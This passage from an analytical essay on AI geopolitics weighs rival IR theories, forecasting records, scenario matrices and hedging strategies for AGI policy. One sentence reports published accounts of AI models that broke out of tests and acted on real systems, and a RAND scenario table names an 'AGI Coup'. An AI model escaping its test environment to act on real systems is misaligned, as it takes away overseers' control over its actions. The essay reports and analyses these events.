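Kreps and Brundage disagree mainly about how competition affects openness and care. Kreps assumes that governments will be able to follow one another's progress through signs such as published test results and the size of training runs. She concedes that an open country could lose out to a secretive one, and that China might prefer secrecy. Brundage expects some transparency about computing power, but not enough to verify how countries use it, and he wants inspections and common standards before relying on that transparency. The volume's editors also see the dispute as being about whether competitive pressure has the effects Brundage describes and makes shared understanding less likely.

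A simple model shows why this premise matters. Let T be the number of years until AGI, a the yearly risk of a disaster caused by misjudgment, and k a measure of how dangerous haste is. For small risks, the total is roughly

aT + k/T.

If a is 0.5% and k is 50%, the total risk is 12.5% if AGI takes 20 years, 10% if it takes ten and 26% if it takes two. Speeding up from 20 years to ten therefore lowers the risk, as Kreps says, but speeding up from ten to two makes it much higher, as Brundage says. If the rush to finish in ten years also makes everyone more secretive, so that a rises to 1.5%, the ten-year risk becomes 20%, which is worse than the 12.5% risk of taking 20 years.

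Kreps and Brundage also differ on timing. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expects AGI limited to tasks done on a computer by the end of 2027. Kreps would therefore consider the arrival of AGI by 2035 fast, but Brundage would consider it slow. They might disagree less about a particular policy than their titles, "Racing Toward Clarity" and "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", imply.

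Events since they wrote give some support to both. In its AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, the Pentagon declares that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This comes close to officially endorsing the trade-off Brundage fears. But in July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute all published accounts of models that had broken out of tests and acted on real systems. Competition did not stop the companies from admitting this, although the reports varied in detail and rigor. Practitioners were evenly divided on whether AGI would give reliable warning signs (39% confident, 39% sceptical), so one of Kreps's main assumptions is still in doubt even among people whose job is to watch for them.

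IR theory can't settle the argument, because both sides accept the theory. They disagree about how companies and governments behave under pressure and about how soon AGI will arrive.

### How forecasters did on AI progress

The record of scored forecasts is better for AI progress than for AI's effects on world politics. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts in AI or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability each group had given to four results that AI later achieved.

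| AI result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse. If the four results were independent, they would have been about 65 times more likely under the experts' probabilities than under the superforecasters'. But they were not independent, because faster general progress in language models would have raised all of them, so the four misses may provide little more evidence than a single miss would.

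The experts' advantage on AI may not reflect better knowledge either. They may expect faster progress in the fields they work in, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture. Climate experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

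Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did a good deal better, but still did not beat the trend rule. For AI, extending the trend would have given forecasters a reasonable defense against the common feeling that progress must soon slow down.

The tournament's organizers had hoped to learn whose long-term warnings to trust, but they found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A good record of forecasting test scores is therefore no reason to prefer either an optimist or a pessimist about war or extinction. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9%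 and superforecasters at 1%.

The institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys experts every month. In one of the first rounds, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The 277 experts answered in August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

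Fourteen months later, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). The forecast's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which looks good. But if the 60% had come from a constant yearly chance until 2040, the chance of success within 14 months would have been only about 7%. A good score on a yes-or-no question with a distant deadline can hide a large error about timing, and timing matters most to a government deciding whether to negotiate now or later.

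Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey round that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months before. The institute also asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time human experts need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

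Yet the same experts still expect AGI much later than the national security practitioners do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if that happened, a 50% chance that it would be by 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so the overall chance reaches 50% several years after that. The practitioners, answering in almost the same months, gave a median date of 2032.

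Definitions explain part of this gap. LEAP's AGI has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The practitioners' survey asked only about human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Even so, a difference of this size can easily outweigh a disagreement between IR theories. Suppose a theorist believes that AGI would raise the chance of a major US-China crisis by the end of 2032 from 5% to 30%. With a 50% chance of AGI by then, the overall risk is

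0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%.

LEAP's median forecasts imply a chance of less than 20% by then, which puts the risk below 10% under the same theory.

World politics can also make forecasts of AI wrong. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts don't mention a possible conflict over Taiwan, which could drastically change how fast AI develops. If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2032 in peacetime, and sees a 15% chance of a war that would delay it beyond that date, the overall chance is 0.85 × 50%, or about 43%. A forecaster who used the 50% to predict how AGI will affect Taiwan would be ignoring the chance that a war there delays AGI.

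## Making policy when the theories disagree

Governments have to decide on export controls, treaties and research budgets long before anyone can know whether the forecasts behind them were right. An official who hears one forecast from a realist and another from a liberal can choose between them, combine them, or look for a policy that would work acceptably whichever is right.

### Combining explanations from rival theories

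In 2010, the political scientists Rudra Sil and Peter Katzenstein made the best-known case for combining theories, an approach they called analytic eclecticism. An eclectic scholar starts with a practical problem, takes causes from several schools and works out how they affect one another in that case. Sil and Katzenstein want each school to continue its own research rather than merge into one grand theory, because that research shows which causes are likely to matter and so keeps eclecticism from becoming a list of every possible cause.

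One of their examples is Robert Jervis's book on American foreign policy after the Cold War. Jervis asked why the most powerful developed countries, such as the United States, Japan and those of western Europe, no longer even plan for war with each other. Realists could credit American dominance, nuclear weapons and common enemies. Liberals could credit democracy, trade and international organizations, and constructivists a shared identity and a norm against violence. Jervis thought none of these was enough alone. He argued that leaders had come to see conquest as difficult and unnecessary, that war had become terribly destructive, and that democracy had made these countries less nationalistic and more alike in their values. The causes also interact. For instance, prosperity now depends less on land, so countries have less to gain from conquest that could justify the destruction of a war.

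Drawing on the combined account, Jervis warned that American unilateralism after September 11, 2001 was eroding trust among these countries. He expected the others to restrain the United States by subtle, coordinated means, whereas a simple balance-of-power theory would more naturally have predicted that they would arm against it.

Critics can object that a mixture of theories will fit any outcome. Suppose a realist gives a US-China AI treaty a 20% chance and a liberal gives it 70%. A forecaster who draws on both theories but waits for the result can cite the liberal's 70% if the governments sign, and the realist's 80% chance of no treaty if they don't. To make a forecast that can be tested, the forecaster has to choose the weights beforehand, such as equal weights, which would give the treaty a 45% chance.

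Fixing the weights also gives a better expected Brier score (lower is better) than picking one theorist at random. If the governments sign, the realist scores 0.64 and the liberal 0.09, an average of 0.365, while the 45% forecast that averages their two probabilities scores about 0.303. If they don't sign, the theorists' average score is 0.265 and the 45% forecast scores about 0.203. The combined forecast is better by about 0.06 in both cases, so an official who can't tell which theorist is more reliable should average their forecasts.

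The long-range forecasts from 1988 and 1997 support averaging predictions. Tetlock and colleagues found that the average of enough people's forecasts beat both the typical individual and the base rate, and that averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. But they averaged the forecasts of individuals rather than those of schools of thought, and an average can't show how causes interact, which is what Sil and Katzenstein care about most.

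Some theories are also hard to combine because they disagree about what is fixed. A realist may take China's desire for power as given, while a constructivist thinks American talk of a race could create it. Sil and Katzenstein advise scholars to set such philosophical disputes aside while working on a problem. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva defends this as a temporary measure that still requires scholars to know each school's assumptions. *Pragmatism, pluralism, and eclecticism* (2020) argues that the approach can't avoid these questions as easily as its supporters claim. The critics have a point here, because a government choosing its words about China needs to know whether those words can change what China wants.

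Another Duck of Minerva post argues for the name "structured pluralism" because "eclectic" can also mean indiscriminate. The new name would help only if scholars also said in advance when each cause should matter.

### Eight worlds for American AI policy

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay republished by the website Kritik Bakış, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that confident advice about AI rests on hidden assumptions. Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman built AI systems for the government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged" (impressive but uneven, with progress eventually hitting limits), whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, so together they describe eight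 possible worlds.

| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main advice for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls as far as possible; explore mutual restraint |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, slow down for safety, share access with allies |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively; strengthen cyber and biological defenses; work with China to keep AI from rogue actors |
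| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back; use any brief lead to build defenses and safeguards |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund long-term industrial policy; adopt AI quickly and sell it abroad; keep export controls |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity; offer partners selective access |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Finance American systems abroad; consider releasing safe versions openly |
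| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

The advice can reverse from one world to another. Strict export controls are central in World 1, but in World 7 they offer less benefit and could even hurt America's efforts to spread its technology. Secrecy, vital in World 1, is nearly useless in World 7.

Sullivan and Feldman think some priorities hold in most of the worlds: computing power and the energy to run it, robotics and manufacturing, basic research, skilled people, risk management, the spread of American systems abroad, and alliances. They advise officials to choose the most likely world as a base case, check each policy against it, and hedge against the worlds where the United States is most exposed. They also suggest that officials ask which policies they could reverse and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. Intelligence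 agencies would watch for signs that another world was becoming more likely.

The answers to the three questions depend on each other, so multiplying their separate probabilities can mislead. Suppose an official gives superintelligence a 30% chance, and gives "hard to copy" and "China is racing" 50% each. Multiplying these gives World 1 a 7.5% chance. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence. If China has a 90% chance of racing when superintelligence is possible, the chance of World 1 rises to 13.5%, and that of World 2 falls from 7.5% to 1.5%.

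The question about copying also covers both models and chips, although models are much easier to copy. The essay notes this difference, but an official filling in the matrix still has to choose "easy" or "hard" for both. Experts surveyed in 2026 split almost evenly on the related question of whether a few actors or dozens would be able to build frontier AI, so there is no obvious base case.

The matrix also doesn't resolve the dispute between realists and liberals. In World 1, Washington might start a crash program or seek an agreement with Beijing to slow down. Sullivan and Feldman call such an agreement fragile. But whether it is worth trying depends on whether China would keep it, which isn't one of the three questions.

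### RAND's scenarios

The research organization RAND also published a set of eight futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025). The paper draws on 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and it selects scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood.

| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
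|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Each row of this table describes an outcome, so an official can't use it to find the right policy for a given situation. Pavel and colleagues say they offer no specific recommendations based on the assumptions behind the scenarios, but their conclusion favors three courses of action. They call investment in American AI research and talent a foundation in several of the favorable scenarios. They think alliances built on shared principles for governing AGI are crucial in the scenarios where American interests are protected. They also say strong safety and alignment work may be necessary whatever happens.

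Only the last of these is meant for every future, and the scenario "Mushroom Cloud Computing" gives a reason to worry about the first. In it, China sees the American lead growing, can't get the chips it needs, and fears falling behind for good. It may then try to take control of Taiwan, much as Japan attacked Pearl Harbor when it feared economic strangulation. Investment that pays off in the favorable scenarios could therefore make this one more likely, especially if Washington combines it with chip controls.

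Other RAND researchers have looked for policies that depend less on knowing the future. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six model strategies and end with several "no-regret" steps. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make the AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course AGI takes, rather than race or slow AI down. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* instead relies on one view of the future, in which the competition is a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to AGI.

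### A worked example

An invented example shows when hedging makes sense. A government doesn't know whether its rival is determined to race to AGI or would hold back if others did. The government can race, negotiate limits, or hedge by funding its own research and defenses while offering talks. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Rival is racing | Rival would reciprocate restraint | Largest regret |
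|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Negotiate | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Hedge | 5 | 6 | 4 |

A policy's regret is the difference between its score and the best score possible in the same situation. If the rival is racing, a government that hedged gets 5 when it could have had 8, a regret of 3. If the rival would have reciprocated, it gets 6 when it could have had 10, a regret of 4. Hedging has the smallest maximum regret of the three policies, even though another policy would have scored higher in each case.

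The regret rule ignores how likely each situation is. If p is the chance that the rival is racing, the expected scores are

race: 8p

negotiate: 10(1 − p)

hedge: 5p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − p.

Hedging has the highest expected score when p is between 4/9 (about 44%) and 2/3 (about 67%). Negotiating scores highest below that range (7 against 5.7 for hedging when p is 30%), and racing scores highest above it (6.4 against 5.2 for hedging when p is 80%).

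The disagreement between theories affects the decision through p. Suppose a realist puts p at 90% and a liberal puts it at 30%, and let w be the official's confidence that the realist is right. Then

p = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w,

and hedging is best if w is between about 24% and 61%. An official who trusts the realist more than that should race, and one who trusts the realist less should negotiate. Disagreement among theorists is therefore not enough to justify a hedge, because an official may have good reason to trust one of them much more.

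Better information could help a government more than a better hedge. If p is 50%, hedging has an expected score of 5.5, while a government that could learn its rival's type before choosing a policy would average 9.

The example also assumes that mutual restraint is better than winning a race. RAND researchers have found that the race to AGI could instead be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Racing would then have no regret in either column, and hedging would never be the best choice. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends such models to include accumulating dangers, such as misuse and misaligned AI, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. Whether hedging makes sense may therefore depend on how dangerous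 AGI is, which IR theory can't determine.

### When hedging is a mistake

Hedging takes money and attention. If that lowered its scores in the example by one more point, to 4 and 5, it would not beat both alternatives at any value of p. Its largest regret, 5, would still be lower than either alternative's, so it would remain the choice under the regret rule. That rule suits an official who has no idea of the odds, but one who can estimate them should use the expected scores.

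Calling a policy "no-regret" can be misleading if it is merely useful in many futures. Strictly, a no-regret policy would have to be the best choice in all of them. Safety research, for example, may help in every future but still take money from something that would have helped more.

The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* says governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. No government can prepare equally for all of them. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that recent presidents could foresee many of the forces behind the crises they faced, but failed to plan for the hardest forms those crises might take. They want officials to prepare for such cases now. This is good advice if it means having a plan ready for a rival that races. But a government that acts as though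 the rival is certainly racing would lose 10 points in the example if the rival would have reciprocated.

A rival may also mistake a hedge for preparations to race. If a rival that would have reciprocated responds by racing, the hedge might score 2 instead of 6. Its largest regret would then be 8, no better than negotiating, and it would never have the highest expected score. The risk depends partly on what the hedge contains. Protecting data centers from sabotage threatens nobody directly, but the weapons that Frelinger and Mueller want for countering an adversary's AI could set off the security dilemma.

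Some choices can't be hedged. A government can't both keep a model secret and publish it, and once people have downloaded the model, nobody can take it back. Export controls are legally easier to reverse, but loosening them won't close the chip factories that a rival has built in the meantime.

The scenarios may also leave out the future that actually happens. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its AI scenarios starting from 25 parameters that could shape the future. If each had only two possible values, there would be more than 33 million combinations. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may share the blind spots of the experts they interviewed. None of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds is defined by a war over Taiwan, though such a war could change all three of their answers at once.

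### Agreed bets between schools

An official's confidence in each school should depend on evidence, but theorists can usually explain away a failed forecast. Tetlock and colleagues want to limit this by making their reputational bets part of an "adversarial collaboration", a method they take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Each side would first have to describe the other's argument well enough to satisfy the other's supporters. Before betting, they would also agree on a test and on which excuses they will accept. Independent reviewers would grade both sides on how hard they resist unwelcome results and on whether they produce new ideas that others can test. A school that went back on a bet without offering a testable reason would fail.

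Their example is the dispute over long-range forecasting. Suppose sceptics see a 10% chance that a jointly designed study will find that experts have a substantial advantage on forecasts more than 25 years ahead, and optimists see a 50% chance. If the study finds that advantage, the odds that the optimists are right should rise by a factor of five. If it doesn't, those odds should fall by a factor of 1.8.

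The same could be done for AI with questions such as these:

- Will the American and Chinese governments sign a binding agreement by the end of 2028 that limits military AI and allows inspections?
- Will the government of Germany or Japan spend at least $20 billion of public money by the end of 2030 on computing power for its own frontier model?

The second question is whether rich allies will rely on American AI, as Germany and Japan have relied on American nuclear protection. The probabilities below are invented.

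| Question | Realist | Liberal | If yes, odds move | If no, odds move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China agreement | 5% | 25% | 5 to 1 toward the liberal | 1.3 to 1 toward the realist |
| German or Japanese model | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 toward the realist | 2 to 1 toward the liberal |

Suppose these are the realist and liberal from the earlier example, the two questions are independent, and an official initially trusts both theorists equally. That puts p at 60%, so the government hedges. If there is no agreement and neither Germany nor Japan builds its own model, confidence in the realist falls to about 39% and p to 53%, and hedging is still best. If there is no agreement but one of those countries builds a model, confidence in the realist rises to 79%, and the government should race. If there is an agreement and neither country builds a model, confidence in the realist falls to 9%, and the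 government should negotiate.

The bets would have to be between named theorists, because realists disagree with one another about how much power states want. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that each side nominate tough but fair questions for the other, so that neither can choose easy ones. Timing is a harder problem, because governments will make many of their important choices about AI before 2030. The bets should therefore include questions that resolve within months, even though these may be weaker tests of the theories.

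The most important question in the example is whether a rival would reciprocate restraint, and it may never be answered if nobody shows any. A government could ask each theorist how likely the rival is to reciprocate a small first step, such as publishing reports of its own military AI accidents for a year, and then take that step.
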